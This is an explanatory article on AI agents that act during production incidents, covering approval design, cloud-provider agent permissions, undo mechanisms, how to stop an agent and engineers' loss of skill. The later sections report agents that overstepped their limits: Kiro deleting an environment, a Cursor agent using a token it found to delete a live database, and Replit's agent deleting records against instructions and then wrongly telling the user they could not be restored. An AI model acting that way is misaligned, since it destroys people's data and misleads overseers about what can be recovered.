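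The warning about stored payments comes near the top because it is most likely to change the answer. Elastic recommends pausing right before the first step that increases the impact on the system. Pausing earlier would delay harmless queries, while a person asked later would be approving something that had already happened.

A record of a decision can easily omit the name of the person who made it. One of Elastic's sample messages begins "Approved by" and then inserts the reviewer's notes, so the reviewer's name appears only if they typed it in the notes. The name should come from the account the reviewer used to log in.

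Afterwards, the same record should show which servers the agent changed, which steps it skipped or failed to complete, and whether payment calls recovered. The agent's own summary is not enough, because it can be wrong. AWS keeps a journal of its agent's reasoning and actions, and the agent cannot alter existing entries.

### When nobody answers

A paused workflow in Elastic's software waits indefinitely unless the team sets a time limit. An open-source tool documented in *Tool policies* denies an unanswered request after five minutes and tells the agent why. Creatio's business software guide, *Set up tool confirmation*, describes a setting that passes an unanswered request to another approver.

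Elastic advises teams never to treat silence as approval, and to let old requests expire. Suppose the payment team releases a corrected version at 15:10. If the request from 14:53 were still open, an engineer who approved it at 15:20 would remove the correction. Elastic also recommends keeping all pending requests in one list that shows each request's age, owner and severity, so that nobody overlooks them.

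However, an automatic refusal leaves the shop losing money. By 15:00, five more minutes without an answer cost at least $37,500, so a team that denies unanswered requests protects its data but harms its customers. The request should therefore go to a second person within a few minutes. Meanwhile, the agent should take a safer step that the team has approved in advance, such as restarting servers in this incident. If the only available fix is irreversible, the agent has to keep calling people.

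### Approving a plan instead of each step

Approvals that are harmless individually can together cause an outage. Suppose a service has ten payment servers, each able to handle 14 calls a second when healthy, and receives 100 calls a second. Three alerts lead to three accurate requests, each to restart one server. The engineer has a good reason to approve each request and approves all three within a minute. During the restarts, the other seven servers can handle only 98 calls a second, so calls begin to time out, checkout retries them, and the load grows.

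*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) argues that users authorise a task and the software checks single operations, but the harm appears in the outcome. An approval record could show "forty-seven green lights" without showing the result of the approved steps. In one of Huang's examples, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted 1,206 records of executives from an investor's database, although the investor had written key limits in capital letters. Huang blames a series of steps that nobody challenged. That may be right, but requiring approval only for deletions might also have saved the records.

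Huang proposes that people approve the desired end state before the work begins. Nispel, who works for a company that sells network equipment, argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that people should review outcomes and boundaries instead of every action. His example shows why boundaries matter. An agent repairs a network at four in the morning and also makes three other changes, each broader than intended. Those changes do not appear in the logs, and the person who reads the logs later assumes that all is well.

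An outcome alone is too loose a thing to approve. An agent with permission to bring 99% of payment calls under 500 milliseconds could do it by turning away most of the customers. A bounded plan also limits the means. For the payment restarts, it could allow the agent to:

- restart the nine servers with the new version, once each and one at a time
- continue only while the restarted servers answer payment calls normally
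- stop when 99% of payment calls finish within 500 milliseconds, or at 15:15
- return to the engineer before doing anything else

The engineer then makes one decision instead of nine, and sees the whole sequence before it starts. People may also read plans more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. But Anthropic doesn't report why, and many users may simply have wanted a different design. No one has shown that people catch more dangerous steps in a plan than in single requests.

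Plans don't fully solve the problem of the three restarts either, because the requests could come from three plans that different people approved. The software that carries out the restarts has to enforce the limit on simultaneous restarts, counting every restart no matter who approved it.

### How Microsoft and Amazon set approval

AWS's and Microsoft's operations agents start from different defaults. Takayama (2026) explains in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* that, until 25 August 2026, updates to the permissions of AWS DevOps Agent had only extended what it could read. AWS's *What's new* entry for that day introduces "directed actions", which are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. The table compares directed actions with the settings of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent.

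| Question | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| May it change infrastructure by default? | It proposes and waits, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks run without approval unless someone changes the setting | No, an administrator must switch this on and assign a role |
| Can the team waive approval? | Yes, for each response plan or scheduled task | No, every change needs approval |
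| Who approves? | An SRE Agent Administrator | The operator, whose name goes into the account's activity log |
| What can approval authorise? | Any Azure command within the agent's permissions, subject to the team's own rules | Only actions on a list that AWS maintains |
| What does the agent do without asking? | Sends emails, posts messages and queries outside data sources | Read-only actions |

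AWS limits what an approval can do. According to the documentation that Takayama quotes, the agent receives temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation and resources. The agent refuses to delete resources even if the operator approves, and directs the operator to delete them with their own credentials. These limits can block a good fix. When Takayama deleted a firewall rule to cause a database outage, the agent proposed restoring the rule but couldn't do so because that action was not on its list of permitted actions. In a second test, with a missing network route, the agent asked for approval, added the route and restored the service.

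An AWS approval may also cover more than one operation. AWS's *ApprovalAction*, a reference for programmers, gives "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject" as examples of buttons. The decision is recorded only as approved or rejected, and the button's text is optional. A team should keep this text in its records, or a reviewer won't be able to tell later how much the operator meant to allow.

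Microsoft gives customers more freedom and leaves more of the work to them. It advises teams to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch the triggers they always approve to autonomous mode. But an engineer with approval fatigue also approves everything, so a perfect record may reflect either good proposals or poor review. A trigger also doesn't determine the fix. Microsoft explains that the same symptom might lead its agent to restart a service in one case and add capacity in another. A team that has approved 20 restarts for high memory and then makes that trigger autonomous has therefore also authorised whatever else the agent may decide to do about high memory.

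Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes a better way to apply the classification of fixes. Administrators can set rules that allow a tool, deny it or make the agent ask first, and a matching rule overrides the run mode. The payment team could let the agent restart servers, make it ask before a rollback and forbid it to delete anything. The on-call engineer would need the administrator role. Otherwise, a rollback at night would have to wait until an administrator was awake.

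On AWS, the same team would have to approve every restart the agent makes. To avoid that, the team could leave routine restarts to an ordinary script with a fixed limit and use the agent only for fixes that deserve a person's attention.

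## Carrying out a fix, undoing it and stopping the agent

An approved fix can still make an outage worse if the agent applies it to every server at once, overlooks something that has changed since the approval, or stops halfway. Zhao and colleagues recommend that agents change a running service in a fixed order. The agent checks the preconditions, previews the change, applies it to a small part of the system and tests the result against the service-level objective. It then widens the change or rolls it back.

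### A rollback in the right order

Suppose the payment team has confirmed that the old version can read and refund the payments stored since 14:00, and approves the rollback at 14:55. The agent first checks the preconditions, the facts that must hold for the change to be safe. The package for the old version must still exist, since a clean-up policy had deleted one in the ARGUS case. The nine servers must still be running the 14:00 release, no colleague may have another change under way, and the payment database must have room for connections from an extra server. If any check fails, the agent returns to the engineer, who approved the change assuming that all of them would pass.

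Before an agent carries out a fix, a dry run lists what the fix would change. Suppose nine of ten servers are faulty, and the agent plans to restart those nine on an older version of the software. If the dry run lists all ten, the agent is about to restart the only healthy one. But a dry run can't show how the older version will behave under load. Testing that requires a canary, a change applied first to a small part of the system.

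The tenth server, which missed the release, has shown that the old version can handle today's payments. However, it has been running since before 14:00 with a full cache, so it doesn't show that a newly started server will work. The faulty servers are short of capacity, so the agent shouldn't take one away for the test. Instead, at 14:56 it starts an eleventh server with the old version and limits it to ten calls a second. Without that limit, an equal share of the traffic could reach 16 calls a second by 15:00. A healthy server can handle only 14, so a good version could fail the test.

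The canary receives 300 calls in half a minute. If it meets the objective, at most about three will be slow. If it behaves like the faulty servers, more than a hundred will time out. A three-minute test would give 1,800 calls, enough to tell a server with 1% slow calls from one with 2%, but the shop would lose too many orders while waiting. If timeouts keep rising steadily, it will lose about 140 orders in half a minute and about 1,200 in three minutes. A broken rollback on every server could lose 6,000 orders a minute, so the half-minute test is still worth the delay.

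If the canary passes, the agent replaces the faulty servers in groups of three and repeats the test after each group. Undoing this change would mean running the faulty release again, which is still better than running servers that accept no payments. The agent therefore keeps each group of faulty servers in service until their replacements pass the test.

### When the command succeeds and the service stays broken

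At 15:01 the platform reports that ten payment servers are running the old version, but retries may still keep the service overloaded. Ten healthy servers can handle 140 calls a second, which is too few if retries have pushed the load to 175.

The team can fix this by switching off checkout's retries for a few minutes. Calls fall to 100 a second, and the servers catch up. At 14:52, when one call in five was timing out, the same step would have made one order in five fail instead of one in 125. So the sequence of the steps matters even when each step is right.

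Each sign of success below leaves something unchecked.

| Sign of success | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The platform accepts the rollback command | It may not have replaced any servers yet |
| All ten servers run the old version and pass their health checks | Retries may still overload them |
| 99% of payment calls finish within 500 milliseconds | Checkout may be turning customers away, so that few calls arrive |
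| The shop completes 100 orders a second | Memory may be growing again |
| Memory stays nearly flat for ten minutes | Some customers may have paid twice, or paid for an order that failed |

A payment call that times out at checkout may still charge the customer. The service's health data doesn't show these charges, so someone has to compare payments with orders. The agent can run that comparison, but it shouldn't close the incident until the results are available.

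### Undoing attempts that fail

Only two of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited change a system without asking each time, and one of those two can also undo its changes. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of agents that repair services on Kubernetes. The agents that detect and diagnose a fault can only read. A mitigation agent makes changes, and an undo agent reverses them.

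STRATUS is built to guarantee that a failed attempt leaves the system no worse than before. Chen and colleagues call this "Transactional No-Regression". It depends on a number for how bad things are:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinite severity. The mitigation agent records the system's state, runs a series of commands and measures severity again. If severity has not risen, the mitigation agent keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state. A completed attempt therefore can't leave severity higher than it was before, so severity after any number of attempts can't exceed its level when the incident began.

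In one of the paper's examples, severity starts at 15. The agent shuts down a program, installs a faulty version and starts it again, and severity rises to 24 and then 30. The undo agent brings it back to 15.

The guarantee limits the state an attempt can end in, but not what customers experience before then. Chen and colleagues call the intermediate values "hidden" because other agents don't see them, but they still affect customers. Their example of a successful upgrade also begins by reducing a program to zero running copies. If an agent did that to the payment service, the shop would lose every order until the copies came back.

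The severity number also omits problems that nobody measures. Suppose the old version of the payment service could not read the new records and therefore charged customers twice. A rollback would still clear the latency alerts and lower the severity number, so the agent would keep the change.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions, and a busy company can break each of them.

Software allows only one of the STRATUS agents to change the system at a time. This restriction doesn't apply to engineers, release tools or another company's agent, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover agents that write concurrently. If the payment team releases a corrected version during an attempted fix, an undo could remove it, just as an outdated approval could. Outside events, such as a real rush of customers, could also raise severity during the attempt and cause the agent to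 undo a good fix.

Undoing an attempted fix must restore the system's earlier state exactly. STRATUS keeps a stack of the earlier states of the resources it changes, and restores them starting with the latest change. It refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that it is harder to restore an application's own data or reverse its interactions with the outside world. A restarted payment server doesn't recover what it held in memory, and the undo agent can't unsend an email. Their rules for detecting destructive commands may also miss some.

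**Bounded risk.** An attempt can contain at most 20 commands. Chen and colleagues chose this limit because agents improved little after about 15 steps. They did not base it on a measurement of the harm that 20 commands could do. The number of commands is a poor measure of harm because one command can shut down every payment server. A better limit for the shop would be to allow only one server out of service at a time and set a deadline for the whole attempt.

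STRATUS also blocks some commands, including those that delete a whole group of resources, open an interactive session or chain several commands together. The agent previews a command before running it where Kubernetes allows this. Without these rules, 10.5% of the commands from the GPT-4o version would have made the agent hang.

With that model, which dates from 2024, STRATUS repaired nine of 13 faults in AIOpsLab, a set of demonstration services with deliberately caused faults. The best rival agent repaired six. STRATUS was slower, taking 13.5 minutes per fault compared with under four.

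Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. With a single attempt, STRATUS repaired two faults. With repeated attempts but no undo, it repaired three, apparently because each failed attempt left the system in a worse state for the next. This is good evidence that undo helps an agent find a fix, although 13 faults are a small sample. But more than 30% of the problems took at least five retries, and on a live service each failed attempt could degrade service for customers again.

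On the second test, ITBench, STRATUS repaired nine of 18 faults with undo and the same number without it. Chen and colleagues found that restarting the affected programs was enough in eight problems, because the software that caused the fault no longer recognised the restarted programs. They warn that this may not work in real systems. In the payment incident, a restart would clear the alert for about 40 minutes, and a test that only checks for immediate alerts would count that as a repair.

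### Agents that carry out runbooks

*Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the other system in the audit that acts without asking each time. It was built at Microsoft, which calls its runbooks troubleshooting guides. Nissist splits these guides and the records of past incidents into small steps. Each step has a purpose, an action and a link from each possible result to what should come next.

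In the paper's example, one service has lost its connection to another. Nissist fills in a query from the guide, runs it, and finds that the network readings have been mostly zero for 30 minutes. According to the guide, that result is a sign of a real fault, so Nissist then checks whether other groups of machines are affected. It runs an action itself only if someone has built the software for it, and passes other actions to the engineer. An and colleagues rejected full automation because the planner might call the wrong tool or skip a step.

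They tested Nissist with 20 on-call engineers, some new and some experienced. Each engineer handled five incidents, some by hand and some with Nissist.

| Result with Nissist | Simple incidents | Hard incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents resolved without human intervention | 77% | 53% |
| Steps that needed a person | 11% | 16% |
| Reduction in time compared with manual work | 98.9% | 94.9% |

At these rates, an hour of manual work shrinks to about 40 seconds for a simple incident and three minutes for a hard one. Much of the reduction presumably comes from engineers not having to search through guides. Each engineer's session lasted 30 to 60 minutes, which suggests they worked on exercises rather than live outages.

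The 77.19% success rate for simple incidents is also puzzling. The smallest number of attempts that gives this percentage is 57, with 44 successes. But 20 engineers who each handled half of their five incidents with Nissist would have made only 50 attempts in all. The figure may be an average of several rates, or the paper may leave out part of the study's design.

The larger gap is that An and colleagues don't report how often Nissist took a wrong action or whether anyone could undo it. A system that follows runbooks quickly will also be quick to follow an outdated one, such as the payment runbook that recommends more servers whenever memory is high.

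### Fifteen months of measured results

The best production evidence comes from a system older and much narrower than language-model agents. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, which Microsoft ran for 15 months in its cloud, Azure, where customers rent virtual machines, several of which share one physical machine. Narya predicts which physical machines will fail within about a week and acts before they do.

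In one case from before Narya, a prediction model gave a machine a 70% chance of failing, and nobody acted. The machine crashed 31 hours later and took 17 virtual machines offline. The control software tried a restart but received no sign that it had worked. The virtual machines returned on other hardware 74 minutes after the crash.

Narya can stop placing new virtual machines on a suspect host, move the existing ones while they keep running, or reload the host's operating system while preserving them. It can also disconnect the virtual machines and move them elsewhere, send the host for repair, or do nothing. Levy and colleagues considered letting it combine these actions freely but judged the risk to customers too high, so it chooses from a short list of fixed sequences.

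Narya uses experiments to find which sequence works best. When a prediction rule marks a machine as likely to fail, Narya randomly assigns the machine to one of the possible responses. It then counts interruptions for 10 to 30 days, including those on the machines that received the moved customers. The count starts when Narya selects a response, so that interruptions while customers wait for a slow response count against that response. A later version gradually assigns more machines to the responses that seem to work.

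The measure is the number of interruptions per 100 virtual machines per year. For illustration, five interruptions among 1,000 virtual machines in 30 days give:

5 / (1,000 × 30) × 365 × 100 ≈ 6.1

Across nine experiments, Narya reduced interruptions by an average of 26% compared with Azure's previous fixed, automatic policy, which would bring 6.1 down to 4.5. Always choosing the best response would have reduced them by 35%, so Narya achieved about three quarters of the possible gain. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, and they did not compare Narya with engineers. But the experiments measured effects on customers, which no test of STRATUS or Nissist has done. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* describes a successor that began operating in 2024 and credits it with a further 36% reduction in reboots.

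Engineers forbid Narya from using some responses to some kinds of failure, limit how often it may choose each response, and cap how many machines it may withhold from new customers at once. Until Narya has enough observations, it uses default odds.

Experiments also show when a once useful response has started to do harm. For example, Levy and colleagues note that a drop in processor speed can warn of a failure. If Azure later slowed processors to save energy, a fixed rule for responding to such drops would start disrupting healthy machines.

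A team could test its payment restarts in the same way if its servers often failed for similar reasons. To have a good chance of detecting a 26% reduction, it would need roughly 200 interruptions under the old policy and a similar period under the new one. A shop with ten payment servers can't collect that many, though Azure can. No one can run a randomised experiment on a faulty release that happens once. Narya's record therefore supports automatic action on frequent, similar faults, but provides little evidence about an agent that improvises.

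### Three changes that went wrong

Agents with much broader permissions have caused damage. In December 2025, an AWS service that shows customers their cloud costs failed in one region. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, four unnamed people told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and involved Amazon's coding tool Kiro. One of them said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. AWS has not published its internal report, so the exact instructions Kiro received are unknown.

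Kiro had the permissions of the engineer who ran it. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer's role was broader than expected and that, by default, Kiro asks before acting. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a second-hand summary of the Financial Times report, says two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes. If so, the engineer's permissions let Kiro bypass that check.

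Amazon blames a misconfigured role, not AI, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption was brief and no customer contacted the company about it. Gizmodo objects that the AI agent made the error in this case, even if a person could have made it too.

The two explanations are compatible, since the role allowed the agent to delete the environment and, if the Financial Times' sources are right, the agent chose to do so. Amazon's argument would clear the agent only if an engineer with the same role would have been just as likely to delete the environment, and neither side offers evidence of this. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

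PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026. The fullest account comes from its founder, Jer Crane, a party to the dispute. He says a Cursor coding agent using Claude was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

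PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage at Railway, which hosted the database. With one command, the agent deleted the live data and the backups stored with it, and nobody had to confirm the command. Railway later recovered the data. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while critics blamed PocketOS for leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it and for not keeping a recent backup elsewhere.

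In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent and had told it to make no more changes. The agent could still write to the live database, and it deleted executives' records without anyone's approval. It told Lemkin that he could not restore them, but he tried a rollback anyway and recovered the records.

Nobody seriously disputes the deletion, but the agent's reasons are uncertain. It told Lemkin that it had panicked. A language model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is true, so engineers should rely on the record of commands. They should also test whether an undo is possible rather than trust the agent's answer. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones, which protects the live data even if an agent doesn't follow its instructions.

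In each case, the agent could delete something its task did not require it to delete. A rule like the one in STRATUS, which blocks a deletion or turns it into a move, would probably have helped in all three. But the cloud company or the database would have had to enforce it, because the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it.

### How to stop an agent

An engineer sometimes has to take a service away from an agent in the middle of a change, and the incident writer Lorin Hochstein expects engineers to end up fighting their agents. Typing "stop" in the chat is only a request. The model won't read the message until its next turn, and any command it has already sent will keep running. It may misread the message or apply it to only one of its tasks, and other agents it has started may never receive it. Lemkin's instruction to make no changes also reached the Replit agent as text.

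A stop mechanism has to work even if the agent does not cooperate. Zhao and colleagues advise teams to keep credentials away from the model, in the software that all its commands pass through. An engineer can then use that software to cut the agent off, whatever the model does.

The engineer first revokes the agent's credentials. This is easy if the agent has its own identity. If it uses the engineer's credentials, as Kiro reportedly did, revoking them also locks the engineer out during the outage. Cancelling a login may leave temporary credentials valid until they expire.

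The engineer should therefore block the agent's writes at the platform as well, so that the payment service and its database refuse them. This matters most when an agent may have found other credentials, as in the PocketOS case. Blocking one identity would not have stopped that agent, but temporarily blocking all deletions would have. The agent can keep its read access because its queries may still help.

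Next, the engineer has to make sure no other agent resumes the work. The payment alert is still active, so a response plan may start a new agent a minute later, and that agent could try to complete the half-finished rollback. The engineer pauses the response plans and scheduled tasks for the service, cancels pending approval requests and withdraws any unfinished plan. A lock can then restrict changes to the service to one named person. Unlike the lock in STRATUS, it has to apply to release tools and other teams' agents too.

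Stopping an agent partway through a change can do harm. If the engineer stops a STRATUS agent after it has reduced a program to zero copies, the program stays off. Blocking every write also blocks the undo agent. Whoever takes over therefore needs separate, working credentials and has to decide whether to finish the change, reverse it or leave the system as it is for now.

That decision requires a record of every change, taken from the platform's own logs. Suppose a refund fails at 14:59 and the engineer stops the payment rollback. The record might read:

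| Time | Change | Result | State at 14:59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:56 | Start an extra server with the old version | Passed the canary test | Handling payments |
| 14:57 | Replace faulty servers 1 to 3 | Confirmed | Replacements run the old version |
| 14:58 | Replace faulty servers 4 to 6 | No reply before the stop | Unknown |
| Not started | Replace faulty servers 7 to 9 | None | Still on the 14:00 release |

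The third row is the most urgent. The platform may have replaced all, some or none of the three servers, and sending the command again could start a second set. The engineer should check what those servers are running before changing anything. The record should also keep each server's earlier configuration, so that the engineer can undo the change to one group without touching the others.

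## Keeping engineers able to take over

An engineer who stops an agent halfway through rolling back a payment service needs a record of the agent's changes, and also needs to know how the service normally behaves and what a restart will do to it. Engineers learn much of this by handling incidents, and they get less of that practice when an agent handles incidents successfully.

### Why automation leaves people less prepared

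In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much of the work as possible and leave operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Those tasks are often watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

Taking over is harder than the routine work was, because the process is already behaving abnormally. The operator also has less practice than before. Physical skills fade without use, and people struggle to recall knowledge they seldom need. Classroom teaching doesn't make up for this because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An out-of-practice operator also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own last action.

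Watching an automated system does little to maintain these skills. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Automation may still seem to work well for years, because its first supervisors used to do the job by hand. She worries that later operators will never acquire those skills, and concludes that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

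Suppose a team of eight engineers handles 40 incidents a month, with one engineer on each. Each engineer handles about five a month, or 60 a year. If an agent closes 34 of the 40, the remaining six give each engineer an average of 0.75 a month, or nine a year. If those six are spread among the engineers at random, each engineer has a 45% chance of handling none in a given month. If one of the six is usually a database fault, each engineer handles a database fault about once every eight months.

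Many engineers build the system they look after, which gives them an advantage over plant operators. That advantage is smaller if an agent also wrote the code.

### When the machine explains itself well

Mica Endsley, who studies how well people keep track of changing situations, extends the argument in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She argues that people find it harder to see an AI's limits as it becomes more capable. They learn what a system can do mainly by using it, and the system may change afterwards. They also pay less attention when it works well, and they are poor judges of what they have missed. Her review of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people felt and how aware they were.

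Fluent language makes this worse. People normally judge information by its source, its age and whether other data conflict with it, and a smooth answer can hide all of these.

Endsley's claim that AI is "still not that intelligent" has held up less well. She was writing about the ChatGPT of 2023, which she said rephrased stored information and predicted the next word. That poorly describes an agent that traces server errors to thousands of fraudulent accounts, as Claude did on New Year's Eve. But her argument about attention doesn't depend on AI being weak, because an engineer has less reason to question an agent that solves 34 of 40 incidents than one that solves ten.

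### Accounts from incident response

In the conference talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed applies both papers to software. He coordinates incidents at the finance company Chime and has collected stories from engineers elsewhere. In one story, a company was replacing a service written in Java with a version written in Go. The new version left some data unlabelled, which caused an incident. The responders asked an AI tool to translate the missing code from Java. They knew little Go, so they struggled to review the result, and they forgot to ask for tests. The translated code caused a second incident.

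Reed estimates that this made the incident two to three times as long, but says he can't prove it. The summary published with the talk generalizes his estimate, claiming that relying too much on AI can double recovery times, with only this anecdote as support. The incident shows how an AI tool can let a team carry on without the expert it needs, rather than how engineers lose skill, since the team knew little Go to begin with. Reed thinks the incident's coordinator would have found someone who knew Go if the team had mentioned the tool, so he asks engineers to say when they are using AI.

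In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026) predicts that average recovery times will fall while complex incidents take much longer to resolve, but he has no measurements yet. He recommends incident simulations, which his employer, Rootly, has helped to develop, so he has an interest in their use.

Kalache uses aviation as his model. Modern turbine engines shut down in flight less than once per 100,000 hours, so pilots practice handling engine failures in simulators, and American airline captains must train or pass a check every six months. He cites TransAsia Flight 235, whose crew misidentified an engine problem and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. The crash shows how little time people can have to take over, but Kalache offers no evidence that automation had weakened the crew's skills.

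### What studies have measured

The measured evidence comes from other kinds of work, mainly programming, medicine and schoolwork. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that was able to write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

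The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the part of the quiz closest to incident work. The assistant saved only about two minutes, and that difference could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because its members had to resolve the errors they ran into. They did the work at Anthropic, so the result goes against the company's commercial interest. But the quiz came right after the tasks and tested how well people had learned something new, so it didn't measure whether they had lost skills they already had.

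The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before and after it was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

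The study had no comparison group. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. It also notes that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using detection software. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. Their true rate could have fallen to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a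 moderate loss. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software, but the trial found no clear lasting gain afterwards.

Results for people who are still learning are more consistent. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people solved fraction problems, and those who had AI help at first later solved fewer problems without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and linked signs of AI use to slower improvement, though not among those on elite contest rosters. The study is observational, so weaker programmers may simply have used more AI.

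There is fairly good evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them, but the evidence on whether experts lose what they know is weak and conflicting. A team should therefore worry first about engineers who joined recently.

### Whether agents can teach

Agents could also help engineers learn. An agent records every query it makes, and a newcomer can ask it at any hour why, for example, it compared memory by software version. Experienced engineers rarely have time to write all this down. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which describes a system that repairs computer networks, claims that the system's playbooks preserve knowledge that only senior engineers used to have. But a playbook that an agent can run does not teach that knowledge to a junior engineer. Fewer incidents also reach the engineers who use this system, so they get less practice.

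Some evidence suggests that AI can teach if people still have to think. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. An unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but the students who used it later scored 17% worse in an exam than students who had no AI. An AI tutor that made students work on each problem raised practice scores by 127% without lowering exam results. Tsipursky also mentions a study in which inexperienced employees seemed to retain what they had learned with AI.

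*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with detection software later did better on measures of quality. The study included only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the software from differences between the doctors.

How people use the assistant may matter more than whether they have one. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the seven programmers who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, close to the group without AI. The four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. The programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more able to begin with.

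An agent that posts a finished diagnosis is more like the unrestricted chatbot than the tutor. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends giving junior staff tasks at the edge of their ability and reducing the agent's help as they improve, instead of having them watch the agent work. Kalache agrees that hearing an agent explain its steps does not replace practice.

### What a takeover demands

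Suppose the agent in the payment incident tries to solve the problem alone, starting at 14:41. It adds four servers and restarts several others, then gives up at 15:00 and pages the engineer. The engineer has to find out what originally went wrong, what the agent has changed and what it is still doing.

The graphs at 15:00 show the fault and the agent's changes together. Memory has dropped on the restarted servers and never rose on the new servers, so the difference between the old and new releases is much harder to see. It helps to start with the telemetry from before the agent's first change, which shows memory rising only on the nine servers with the new release between 14:00 and 14:41. The engineer should then read the platform's record of changes, and stop the agent if it still has restarts waiting.

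Reed points out that automation, unlike a human colleague, can't tell others what it is working on or drop it when someone needs help. Engineers can question and redirect language-model agents, which narrows that difference, but the record of what an agent has done is still safer to rely on than its answers.

Engineers need time to understand the state of the system before they take over. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. With the shop losing $7,500 a minute at 15:00, a quarter of an hour would cost more than $110,000. The agent should therefore call the engineer when its first fix fails, rather than trying every other fix first.

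Bainbridge also suggests gaining time with responses that people have practised enough to carry out with little thought. The payment team could practise holding back traffic and restarting the servers one at a time.

### How automation can hide a fault

An automatic system that compensates for a fault can hide the fault until it can no longer compensate. In Reed's example, an aircraft has a damaged rudder, and the autopilot corrects a little more as the problem grows, so the flight seems normal to the pilots. When the autopilot can correct no further, it switches off, and the aircraft suddenly swings to one side.

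The same could happen in the shop if the agent had standing permission to restart payment servers. After the faulty release, it could restart each of the nine servers about every half hour, before memory filled up enough to slow payments. The service would meet its objective all afternoon, and nobody would get a page.

But each restart takes one of the ten servers offline for about a minute, which cuts capacity from 140 calls a second to 126. If an evening sale brings 135 orders a second, ten healthy servers could handle them, but during each restart calls queue up and time out, and checkout starts retrying them. The engineer who gets the page sees a real rush of customers and may never suspect a release from several hours earlier.

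Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor what they control for unusual changes and fail obviously. For the payment team, this means counting the agent's repairs as well as the service's errors. Nine servers that each restart every half hour produce 18 restarts an hour. If a normal day has two, a simple rule could open a ticket after the fifth restart and page someone if the count keeps rising.

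### Practice and what it costs

Engineers don't need to preserve every skill. Reed notes that few programmers still write assembly, the language closest to the machine, because compilers do it for them. During an incident, engineers can look up a command's exact syntax, but they need to already have the habit of testing one explanation against another.

The table gives illustrative figures for the team of eight. A routine incident takes an engineer 45 minutes and the agent ten, so the 34 incidents the agent handles each month save engineers 25.5 hours.

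| Practice | Engineers' time per month |
|---|---|
| Each engineer does a two-hour drill every quarter with the agent off | 8 hours, including preparation |
| Engineers handle six of the 34 routine incidents themselves | 4.5 hours |
| Engineers write down a likely cause before they read the agent's brief | A few minutes |
| Each engineer works through one incident that the agent handled | 2 hours 40 minutes |

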